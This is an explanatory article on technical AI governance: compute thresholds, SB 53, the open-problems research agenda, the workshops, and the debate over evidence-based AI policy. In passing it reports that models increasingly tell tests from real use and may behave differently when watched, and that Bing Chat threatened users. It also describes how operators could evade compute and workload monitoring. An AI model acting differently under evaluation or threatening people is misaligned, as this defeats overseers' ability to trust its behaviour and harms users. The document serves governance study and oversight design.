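# Technical AI governance: joint work between university policy centers and machine learning groups

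## Policy centers, machine learning groups and what each brings to AI governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tool-building that supports decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include estimating how much computing a company used to train a model, designing a way for a government to check that estimate, and designing a test whose result a regulator can act on. The paper uses "governance" broadly, for all the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. It distinguishes the field from AI safety research, which tries to make the systems themselves safer, but acknowledges that the two overlap in places. For example, a training method that stops a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen is safety research, while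 a method that lets an outsider confirm that the developer used it is technical AI governance.

Technical AI governance needs people who understand how governments make decisions and people who understand how AI models behave. Universities mostly employ these two groups in different departments. Since 2023, technical AI governance has become the main field in which they work together.

### The two kinds of university unit

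A policy center is a university unit of law, public policy or international affairs scholars who advise government or study it. Examples include Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, whose co-director, Robert Trager, works on international relations. Most of the staff are lawyers, political scientists and economists, often with a few former officials among them. They write long, heavily footnoted law review articles and short policy briefs, testify before legislatures, and comment on rules that agencies have proposed. They hope to convince legislators' aides, agency lawyers and judges, who have to decide by a certain date and usually have no way to check a technical claim.

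The brief is the least familiar of these forms to scientists. Chen and Metcalf (2024) wrote one, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, for the research institute Data & Society because the word "sociotechnical" kept appearing in policy documents whose readers might not know it. They begin with a definition that a legislative aide could copy into a memo. The word means treating society and technology as one system in which neither part can be understood alone.

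A machine learning group builds, trains or tests AI models. It typically consists of a professor, some doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and whatever computing they can afford. Its main product is the conference paper, often with code and datasets attached so that other groups can rerun the work or build on it. The largest conference, NeurIPS, drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and more than 25,000 submitted papers in 2025, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). A group must convince the reviewers, who are other machine learning researchers looking for new findings. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, observes that surveys and meta-analyses carry less prestige among these researchers than primary research. However, an official with one free hour would probably get more from a good survey than from any single experiment.

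Each side covers a gap in the other's knowledge. Policy scholars know which powers an agency holds, what evidence a court will accept and when a bill can still be amended, but they may not know that a measurement their draft calls for does not exist. Machine learning researchers know what can be measured, what resources that takes and how an engineer would cheat. Working alone, they tend to publish results in a form that officials cannot use. Bommasani doubts that plain-language summaries of papers will help much, because, unlike a well-written brief, they do not fit the evidence to a particular policy decision.

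A few people work in both policy and machine learning. Peter Henderson holds appointments at Princeton in computer science, public affairs and the Center for Information Technology Policy. His Stanford Law School biography lists a law degree and a doctorate in computer science. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, is an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. The Belfer Center's website lists Anka Reuel as both a fellow there and a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford.

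### Models, chips and tests

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Engineers do not write out the rules it follows. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 30 countries and international organizations helped to guide, almost all current models are neural networks, which consist of many small processing nodes arranged in layers. In the simplest version, a node multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a stored number, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. The stored numbers are the model's weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the modest amount of code needed to run them has the model.

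Training sets a model's weights. The model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, gives the model a broad base of knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the weights stay fixed and the model computes an answer. Training and inference are less cleanly divided than they used to be, because many models now work through a problem in written steps before answering, and spending more computation on those steps makes them more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation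 during use.

All of this runs on specialized chips. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics and can do many multiplications at once. Developers connect thousands of them into a cluster that works on one job. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The same chips can also run trained models for users, and an observer cannot tell which of the two a GPU is doing by looking at it.

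The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations that went into a model. It is a quantity, like the distance a car has covered, and it is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations *per second*. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is

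20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model is also different from the system that a company builds on it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 was a model in 2025, while ChatGPT was a system that combined several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. A system can be safer than its model if it includes a filter that blocks harmful requests before the model receives them. It can also be more capable if it includes scaffolding, which is extra software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer.

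An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or causes. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which makes scores comparable across models. A programming benchmark might contain several hundred software bugs and score a model by how many it repairs.

### One rule and the questions inside it

A hypothetical rule might require developers of models trained above a set amount of compute to test them for dangerous abilities and report truthfully. The rule is short, and most legislators would feel they understood it.

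The invented rule is similar to a California law already in force, but blunter and easier to analyze. That law is the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known by its bill number, SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, companies must publish documents on their safety practices, including how they tested their models for dangerous capabilities. The law firm ZwillGen notes that large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them.

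The rule's drafters would have to specify how to count "a set amount of compute." The sum above used the speed that the chips sustained. If the developer had instead used an advertised top speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second, which chips seldom reach in real work, the same training run would have come to about 10²⁶ FLOP, two and a half times as much. If the threshold fell between the two figures, whether the rule covered the model would depend on the counting method. The drafters would also have to decide what to include, such as runs that developers abandon halfway. Another case is distillation, in which a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher." Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune other models, in one case for a reported $10,000 or so. The drafters would have to decide whether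 the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total, and who "the developer" is when one company trains a model and another alters it.

The operator, the party that runs the chips, holds the records of how they are used. An inspector outside the building could learn how much electricity it draws, and perhaps how many chips the company bought, but could not tell from either figure what the workload was, meaning the job the chips were doing. Verification means checking an operator's claims about how the chips were used without relying on its word. One proposed method is attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement about the software or model it is running. An operator may have legitimate as well as bad reasons to resist intrusive checks, since the same records can expose trade secrets and customers' data.

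The next phrase, "test them for dangerous abilities," raises the question of what a test measures. For example, one fear is that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. A benchmark of virology questions is easy to run, but a high score shows only that the model can answer virology questions. Finding out whether a novice with the model would get further in a laboratory than a novice with a search engine takes an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so their behavior in tests may be a poor guide to their behavior in use. The rule also doesn't specify whether the developer should test the model alone or the whole system, including its filters.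 A system with filters might refuse every dangerous request even though the model alone would comply. This difference matters a great deal if the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the filters.

The rule doesn't specify who may run the test. If the developer runs it, the developer is judging its own work. A hired auditor, a government institute or a university group could run it instead, but each would need access to the model. Black-box access means sending the model queries and seeing its outputs. White-box access means inspecting or modifying the model's weights and internal activity, which allows deeper tests but carries a greater risk of theft. Outsiders who probe a model without permission can have their accounts banned or face legal threats. This has led to proposals for a safe harbor, a promise or rule that protects researchers who act in good faith.

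The last problem, *what the words mean*, affects the whole sentence. Bengio and colleagues use "compute" for the hardware, software and infrastructure behind AI, and note that others use it for the chips alone or for the rate at which a processor calculates. The rule needs another meaning, the total number of calculations. "Dangerous" needs a definition too. California's statute uses the term "catastrophic risk," which includes a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Lawyers will recognize "foreseeable" and "material" as terms that courts have worked on for generations, but machine learning researchers will not find a number they can compute.

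According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements by exempting those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is sensible because it avoids punishing honest mistakes. But a developer who reasonably trusts a poor test and reports its result accurately has probably complied, so a legal duty of honesty can't make disclosures more informative than the tests behind them.

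### From 2023 to late 2026

Compute entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI used an amount of training compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. The European Union's AI Act set its own threshold in 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of AI-related laws across 128 countries that had already risen from one in 2016 to 28 by 2023. In a July 2024 talk previewing the open-problems paper, Bucknall (2024) described technical work as strictly in the service of political and social solutions. A first workshop on the field took place in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. Soder's *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight* announced participants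 from American, British, Canadian and EU government bodies. California's governor signed SB 53 that September. ICML hosted the *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* in 2026, and by October of that year Casper and Reuel were leading a laboratory of nearly the same name at Harvard, described on the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* page.

The people involved disagree about what the joint work is for. Reuel, Soder and colleagues argue that governments are asking for things that nobody yet has the technical means to deliver, and that researchers should build those means. Bommasani wants policy to rest on rigorous evidence and scientific consensus, and wants AI researchers to organize to reach that consensus. Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* that technical assessments alone can never be enough, because AI always operates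 within institutions and power relations that take social scientists and humanists to understand.

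## The case for building technical tools, and the teams formed to build them

People who want technical researchers to build tools for AI governance argue that officials often can't tell whether they need to act, have little information for comparing their options, and lack the tools to carry out the option they choose. Reuel and colleagues give an example from export controls, in which the US government had the legal power to act and used it, but relied on a weak technical specification. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of advanced chips to China and defined the restricted chips by their specifications. Nvidia's A800 chip fell outside the definition but could still do complex AI work, and it was a top seller in China until the government revised the rule a year later.

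The EU's AI Act sets some requirements that existing technical methods can't meet. Article 55 requires the providers of some general-purpose models to run evaluations with standardized protocols, but for some risks no evaluation exists. Article 50 requires that people be able to detect AI-generated media. One possible method is watermarking, which adds a signal to a model's output that people can't perceive but a program can detect. Reuel and colleagues judged that the detection tools of the time could not meet the requirement, since text watermarks aren't robust and people may be able to fake them. They also warn that weak tools can do harm. For example, if a law requires safety evaluations before a product goes on sale, poor evaluations give everyone a false sense of security.

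Companies lack the tools too, as Soder pointed out before the 2025 workshop, so even a company that wants to comply may have no reliable way to do so.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI, made a political argument for such tools at a Washington conference in the spring of 2025. According to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), he complained that people in policy debates assume they must choose between innovation and safety, and argued that new technology can remove the need to choose, as it has in some earlier disputes. At the same conference, Representative Bill Foster listed location checks for advanced AI chips among his priorities for Congress. Reuel and colleagues list accurate detection of a chip's location as an unsolved problem.

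Sources differ on how far AI governance problems are technical. Reuel and colleagues write that the barriers are in many cases "at least partly technical." The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls modern AI governance problems "fundamentally technical" on its *Technical AI Governance Programme* page, which is used to recruit doctoral students. The weaker claim requires some decisions to be waiting on a measurement or a tool, and the examples above show that some are. The stronger claim would require most decisions to be, and nobody has shown that.

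### What the open-problems paper contains

Reuel and colleagues published the fullest statement of this view as a paper in July 2024, and it appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. They use "technical" to mean work in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and they leave out governments' own use of AI.

They think such work can help in three ways. It can *identify* where someone should intervene. For example, a researcher who follows progress in AI video can better predict the risk from deepfakes. It can *inform* choices that officials already face, such as whether to require developers to register or only to disclose, or whether to set rules in advance or judge cases afterward, since the better option may depend on technical details. And it can *enhance* the options by supplying a mechanism that did not exist. With a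 robust way of testing models through black-box access, outside auditors could do more thorough work without seeing the weights. They suggest a parallel in finance, where banks and their supervisors already use specialized technology for compliance and oversight.

The authors organized the problems by six capacities (things someone might need to do) and four targets (the parts of an AI system they might do them to). They paired four of the capacities with each target separately, and the table gives one example for each pairing.

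| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding illegal or harmful items in a dataset | Telling what kind of workload a cluster is running | Making evaluations reliable | Measuring effects on users and society |
| **Access** | Letting auditors study a dataset without exposing private data | Sharing public computing resources fairly | Giving outsiders more than black-box access | Letting researchers study user logs |
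| **Verification** | Checking which data a developer trained on | Checking where a chip is | Proving who trained a model | Confirming that the audited model is the one in use |
| **Security** | Stopping people from extracting training data | Making chips hard to tamper with | Preventing theft of weights | Making models resist harmful modification |

The other two capacities apply to all the targets. Operationalization means turning a goal such as fairness into a requirement an engineer can meet, and working out what to do when a model already in use is found to have a flaw. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking the whole field, including its risks, trends, environmental impact and supply chains. In total, the paper lists 38 problem areas and 101 sample research questions.

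The cell for assessing compute shows how a policy need becomes a research question. President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A government that relies on these reports will miss developers who don't report, so it would like a second source. The obvious source is cloud companies and data center operators, which already collect high-level data about their customers' workloads. Customers have good reasons to keep the details private, so the research question is whether the high-level data alone, such as patterns of processor activity, is enough to sort workloads into training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

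Hardware, software and algorithms keep changing, so a classifier that works this year may fail next year. A customer with something to hide can also add noise to the pattern, or split one job among several accounts, cloud providers or clusters. The policy need has therefore become an adversarial classification problem, a kind that machine learning researchers have often worked on.

The cell for verifying deployment starts from a different worry. Suppose an auditor tests a model and finds it safe. Users would like to know that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. Reuel and colleagues describe a scheme that might establish this:

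1. The developer loads the model, with the software that handles its inputs and outputs, onto computers with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware capable of attestation.
2. The auditor tests the model there and asks the enclaves for a signed certificate of exactly what the test covered. A public registry stores it.
3. A user later requests a certificate along with each answer and compares it with the one in the registry. If the company has changed anything, the two won't match.

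Most of the open questions are about practical problems. The extra computation would limit the scheme to a few critical systems. Companies may change their models more often than anyone can audit them, so many mismatches would mean only that the audit was out of date. Users would need an easily noticed signal, like a browser's warning about an insecure website. It is also unclear whether the scheme would stop an auditor from stealing the weights.

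### Who wrote it, and for whom

Anka Reuel at Stanford and Ben Bucknall at Oxford led the paper, with 31 co-authors. Bucknall did the work while at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. GovAI now tells applicants on its *Visiting Position* page that past scholars used their time there to help define the field. The co-authors came from universities including MIT, Cambridge, Berkeley and Montreal, from think tanks in the US and Europe, and from companies such as Hugging Face and Cohere. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as an employer, though one acknowledged a grant from OpenAI and another funding from Google. The author list therefore lacks the engineers who would probably know best what these tools would cost to run on the largest clusters.

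The authors began by searching Google Scholar and SSRN, a site where legal scholars and social scientists post drafts, for work that combined the word "technical" with AI and with governance or regulation. They report no results from titles or abstracts, which is surprising for such common words. They also drew on the wider governance literature and on discussions with more than 30 researchers and practitioners. They added the targets to the grid only after five experts had criticized an early version. The authors acknowledge that the grid reflects the perspectives of the people who made it, and that there is no ground truth to test it against.

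A table near the front sorts the 38 problem areas by the reader's training. It lists 24 for machine learning theorists, 17 for cryptographers, and 12 for applied machine learning researchers, none of them under verification. This should help anyone putting a team together, because a policy center looking for a technical partner would probably call the machine learning group first and might never think of the cryptographers. The table has no row for law or political science, which is reasonable in a guide for technical readers. One odd result is that translating governance goals into regulatory requirements, the problem closest to a lawyer's ordinary work, appears only under applied machine learning.

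### What the authors don't claim

Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether any governance proposal is desirable or would work. They call many of the tools hypothetical and speculative and don't claim that anyone can build them. They describe some as dual-use. For example, a mechanism in chips that lets a government see who is developing the largest models could also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

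Some of the goals conflict. For example, broad access to a model can weaken its security. A smaller conflict involves LAION-5B, a dataset of image links and information about the images. If its maintainers delete the links to harmful images, anyone can locate those images by comparing the old version with the new one. A way to remove links without revealing which ones were removed would fix this, but it might also help a developer hide changes from outsiders who rely on public change logs.

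The authors write that solving every problem in the paper would not solve AI governance. Some questions need mostly political answers, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions about it. The authors warn against techno-solutionism, the habit of relying on technical fixes for social problems, but they expect progress on the technical problems to make governance more robust on balance.

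The tools also differ in how much they have already achieved. In the two-page brief for policymakers that ends the paper, the authors say that data on AI trends has already proved crucial for informing policy, while hardware mechanisms for governance are largely unproven. On that evidence, the case for funding measurement is much stronger than the case for relying on enforcement built into chips. The authors also ask government AI safety institutes to do their own research across the field, beyond the model evaluations they concentrate on.

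### Two workshops at a machine learning conference

Of the eight organizers of the July 2025 workshop in Vancouver, Bucknall, Reuel, Soder and Trager had written the open-problems paper together. Two others, Maike Osborne and Fazl Barez, work with Trager at Oxford. The papers in the program of ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) have between two and 34 authors. Bommasani co-wrote two of them, including the one with 34. People who want scientific consensus to come first evidently write papers with people who want to build tools. The page for the evening social, TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), gives an attendance of 225, a respectable number for a new field, though tiny by the standards of machine learning.

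The second workshop took place in Seoul on July 10, 2026. In their proposal, Soder and Wei argued that the field still had no consistent venue of its own despite growing interest. An annual workshop only partly solves this, because someone has to propose it each time and the conference has to accept it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had six papers at the workshop on technical tools. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) shows their range. Peter Barnett discusses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait while chips spread and algorithms improve. Robi Rahman simulates whether developers could evade compute rules by splitting training across many small clusters. Aaron Scher reviews more than 20 ways states could check compliance with limits on AI research. Scher's easiest option, whistleblower protection, needs no technical research.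 The other three papers propose methods for monitoring chips and data centers, and one of them, by Naci Cankaya, won the best paper award.

MIRI wants an international agreement that restricts AI training, and much of this work would help enforce one. Reuel and colleagues could stay neutral because they were writing a catalog of problems. A group that spends a year on one of those problems usually wants a particular policy to succeed, and a legislator reading its results should know which policy that is.

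### Oxford and Harvard

Trager, from international relations, and Osborne, a professor of machine learning, co-direct the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The initiative runs its technical program with Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, and its student supervision also combines technical and policy expertise. According to its *Studentship Structure* page, students who enter directly propose a project to the computer science or engineering department and get one technical and one policy co-supervisor. Others enter through a doctoral training center and take a year of advanced technical coursework before the initiative matches them to a governance project.

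On its *How to Apply?* page, the initiative encourages applicants to read the open-problems paper before they draft a proposal. It has also advertised for a *Postdoctoral Researcher* to spend two years on classifying and verifying workloads, one of the problems in the paper, discussed above in connection with developers who don't report. The initiative, which is on the governance side, also pays for a three-year post in the University of Oxford's engineering department, advertised as *Programme Officer* (2026).

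Oxford also has a newer hardware lab, co-directed by Trager and Amro Awad. The lab plans to turn governance ideas into chip designs and then early prototypes, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page. It is particularly interested in agreements between states that don't trust each other, and in how to enforce those agreements without interrupting AI systems that people already depend on. It expects to release its first design profile in late 2026.

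For now, Oxford's output is mostly written. In 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published work on the inner workings of models, verifiable chip manufacturing, investors and the G20. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* analyzes how states could check one another's compliance with international agreements. It deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions hold up if things go badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applied the open-problems format to a neighboring subject. Its 29 authors include Trager, Casper and Jessica Newman, who all worked on the earlier paper. The field is small, and the same names keep recurring. Cankaya, the prizewinner in Seoul, is an affiliate of Oxford's hardware lab, and Oxford's publication list includes one of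 the MIRI papers.

Casper and Reuel's Technical AI Governance Research (TAIGR) Lab brings computer scientists into a school of public policy at Harvard, whereas Oxford's program is in an engineering department. According to the Belfer Center, the lab evaluates AI capabilities, studies AI's diffuse effects on society, and examines which governance interventions work and why. The open-problems paper set aside this last question. Casper and Reuel want to compare evaluation results with records of real use and real incidents, so that policy can adjust as the technology changes.

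The lab's flagship report is a "pre-mortem" on the first major act of terrorism that uses AI. It draws on three years of criminal misuse of advanced models to make nine predictions and sketch two scenarios. The report is closer to a forecast than a tool, though readers can later check its predictions. The lab's other listed work includes the AI Observatory, a public dataset on how people use AI. Casper also supervises projects through MATS, a research training program. According to MATS's *Stephen Casper* page, project topics include making downloadable models harder to misuse and auditing laws for technical ambiguities and loopholes. Auditing laws takes few resources by the standards of machine learning, and a legislature could use the results within weeks.

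### Looser arrangements elsewhere

At Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge, the collaboration depends more on particular people and projects. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a risk-management standards profile for general-purpose AI in 2023, which Reuel and colleagues cite. Its authors include Newman and the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Berkeley's Risk and Security Lab began with $1.86 million from Founders Pledge, according to the charity's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* page. The lab studies existential threats from advanced military technologies, so AI is only part of its work.

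Casper was already working on technical AI governance at MIT as a doctoral student in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group, a computer science group, according to SCAI's profile *Stephen Casper* (2025). Shayne Longpre, also at MIT, led the Data Provenance Initiative, whose members audited a large collection of open fine-tuning datasets. They cataloged the sources, creators and licenses because people who combine datasets often misstate the licenses. A developer who wants to respect creators' terms can use such a catalog directly, but extending it to more datasets takes a lot of labor. Nitarshan Rajkumar of Cambridge co-wrote the open-problems paper, and a team of Cambridge computer scientists took part in the Vancouver workshop.

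One of the clearest counterparts outside the US and the UK is the technical AI governance unit at interface, a Berlin think tank, with Soder as its acting head. Its main contribution to the field so far may well be the two ICML workshops. Two of the open-problems authors, Yoshua Bengio and Alan Chan, came from Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

Lingnan University in Hong Kong has its own workshop series. The announcement of the *2025 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance (TAIG)* (2025) describes a day and a half of talks and panels on human-centric AI, AI agents and open-source AI, held alongside ECAI, a European AI conference. The organizers scheduled the next edition, *TAIG 2026*, for November 27 and 28 in Hong Kong and asked for two-page abstracts, with full papers due at the end of December. The series has the same initials as Reuel and colleagues' field but a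 somewhat different scope. Technology for human-centric AI could easily include work that improves the systems themselves, which Reuel and colleagues mostly exclude.

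## The case for evidence and scientific agreement first

A government that could count a developer's training compute exactly would still have to decide how much compute makes a model worth regulating. AI researchers disagree about that threshold, which risks matter most, and how soon they will arrive. Some of them therefore think that scientists and policy scholars should begin by producing better evidence, synthesizing it, and finding out what experts agree on, so that rules can be based on the results.

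A dispute over a California bill, SB 1047, prompted an early statement of this view. In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues called for evidence of risk to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The 17 authors, from ten universities and research institutes, did not define "highly committal." Days later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

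The authors wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that an AI model adds beyond what people can already do with older technology such as a search engine. They also proposed a blueprint that pairs conditions with policy responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help criminals run large cyberattacks could still agree on what a government should do if a model shows that ability. The blueprint works only if someone tests for the ability and reports the results, which governments may first have to require.

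Bommasani, the statement's lead author, later divided the work into three steps. Researchers, companies and journalists generate evidence. Others synthesize it by weighing many findings together. The last step is scientific consensus, which he defines as general agreement among a field's experts, built on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. He argued in 2025 that AI policy had plenty of evidence being generated, a few bodies synthesizing it, and no real mechanism for forming consensus.

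### Whether the research is good enough to use

Israel and Gabryel Mason-Williams argue in *Reproducibility* (2025) that AI researchers publish quickly and rarely check one another's results, so policymakers can't easily tell real findings from accidents. They call a finding reproducible if a different team reaches it with its own materials and a changed method or dataset, which is a stricter test than rerunning the original code.

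Other fields have run into trouble by relying on findings that had not been replicated. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that a country's growth falls sharply once its external debt passes 60% of national income. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recount arguments that this encouraged austerity in Britain and a debt limit in the eurozone. Researchers who tried to replicate the result found missing data and calculation errors, and a corrected analysis showed no common trend across the countries. In cancer biology, a project set out to repeat 193 experiments from influential papers but managed to repeat only 50, and the effects it found were 85% smaller on average than the originals. Psychologists who repeated 100 studies got a significant result in the same direction as the original for 36% of them.

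The evidence for a similar crisis in AI is thinner. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams counted how many NeurIPS papers mention GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Mentions have risen over five years, but many papers still have none. They acknowledge that a paper can mention GitHub without providing working code, and that even working code doesn't guarantee the finding holds elsewhere. To know how bad the problem is, someone would have to repeat a sample of AI studies, as the psychologists did with theirs.

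Their remedies are sensible even if the crisis turns out to be mild. Researchers would preregister experiments, publicly recording their predictions and methods before seeing any results. They would use larger samples, which most AI researchers can do without recruiting volunteers, though they need the computing power. They would also publish negative results, which a regulator needs as much as positive ones when deciding whether a danger is real.

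A lot of unreviewed AI research already reaches American regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the research citations in those comments. Fewer than half of the distinct preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, although the recent ones have had little time to do so.

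Politicians also choose which science to read. Tran and colleagues cite a study of US congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5% of cited papers were cited by both sides of the party divide. This is probably the best practical argument for Bommasani's last step. Two parties that read different research can each claim to follow the evidence, but a statement of what most experts believe would at least be harder for either to ignore.

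### Lessons from the climate panel

Bommasani uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The United Nations set up the panel in 1988, and it has produced six major assessments since. He says governments and organizations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly through the year and argue until they agree, instead of voting.

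When IPCC authors cannot agree, they can use calibrated language, in which ordinary words have fixed numerical meanings. "Likely," for example, means a probability of at least 66%. They can also describe competing interpretations and attach comments from authors or reviewers who dissent. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that departs from the science. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they should not renegotiate its content in the UN climate talks, which leaves them to argue about what to do.

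Critics whom Bommasani cites say that the IPCC's search for consensus favors expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme ones. This could be worse for AI, since experts disagree most about its extreme risks. AI researchers also depend on developers for much of their data, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies. And an IPCC cycle lasts five years or more, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

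Bommasani wants NeurIPS to take on building scientific agreement, starting with inexpensive pilots. A standing working group would hold discussions throughout the year and report its conclusions at the conference. A one-year track would invite papers that try to settle a question, such as surveys of scientists' views or analyses of conflicting results. The conference would also stage debates and survey the community before and after it. The surveys seem the most useful for the effort involved, since they don't require agreement. It would help officials to know whether 55% or 95% of researchers share a view, and researchers in language processing ran a survey of this kind in 2022.

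He expects some colleagues to object that AI researchers disagree too deeply. He answers that people who disagree about the risks can often agree on better ways to measure them and on a procedure for reducing the uncertainty. He would start with narrow technical topics, such as which evaluations to trust, and leave aside whether regulating AI is a good idea.

His argument is weakest on independence. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, as he acknowledges, and many attendees and some of its leaders come from industry. He thinks the conference can manage these conflicts much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But those rules mostly deal with individuals, for instance by stopping a reviewer from judging a collaborator's paper. They weren't designed for cases where the sponsors would have to obey the rule under discussion.

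### How a demand for proof can delay action

President Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science," which Tran and colleagues discuss, directs federal agencies to base decisions on reproducible, transparent research. If AI research is as patchy as the Mason-Williamses believe, an agency that applied the order strictly could reject most of the studies it received and conclude that it had no basis to act.

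Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) fear roughly that outcome in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They don't object to evidence, but they argue that the evidence available at any moment is a biased sample of the risks, so requiring a high standard of proof means neglecting the same kinds of risk every time.

One source of bias is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Another source of bias is that some harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily detect when a model insults a group of people, but subtler prejudice in its associations often remains after developers fix the insults. A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.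 The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also argue that industry shapes the evidence and gains from delay. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels spent decades arguing that more research was needed before anyone acted. The critics point out that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not list. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any.

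The history doesn't fit this account neatly. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which broadly sides with the critics, notes that some AI executives publicize the dangers of their own technology, though perhaps to make themselves look indispensable to regulators. Tran and colleagues also did not find that companies overwhelmed agencies with technical papers; in comments of equal length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited more law and government material than the companies themselves. But companies can also lobby in private, and a citation in a public comment may change nothing. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

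The critics can make their case without the tobacco comparison. An argument can be right even if someone benefits from it, and the people who wrote the 2024 statement may just have been worried about bad laws. The Bing Chat example is more persuasive because it doesn't assume a conspiracy. A company had information that outsiders needed, but publishing it would have been embarrassing and no rule required it, so regulators would not have gotten that report by waiting longer.

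### The rules on which they disagree

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including several that the 2024 statement also discussed.

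| Kind of rule | The 2024 statement | The 2025 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing information about models | Favors more transparency, but wants research on how much | Require it now |
| Registering advanced models | A registry might help | Require it now |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Calls for it, without saying whether the law should compel it | Require internal and independent assessments |
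| Reporting incidents | Wants a mechanism for reports | Require timely reports |
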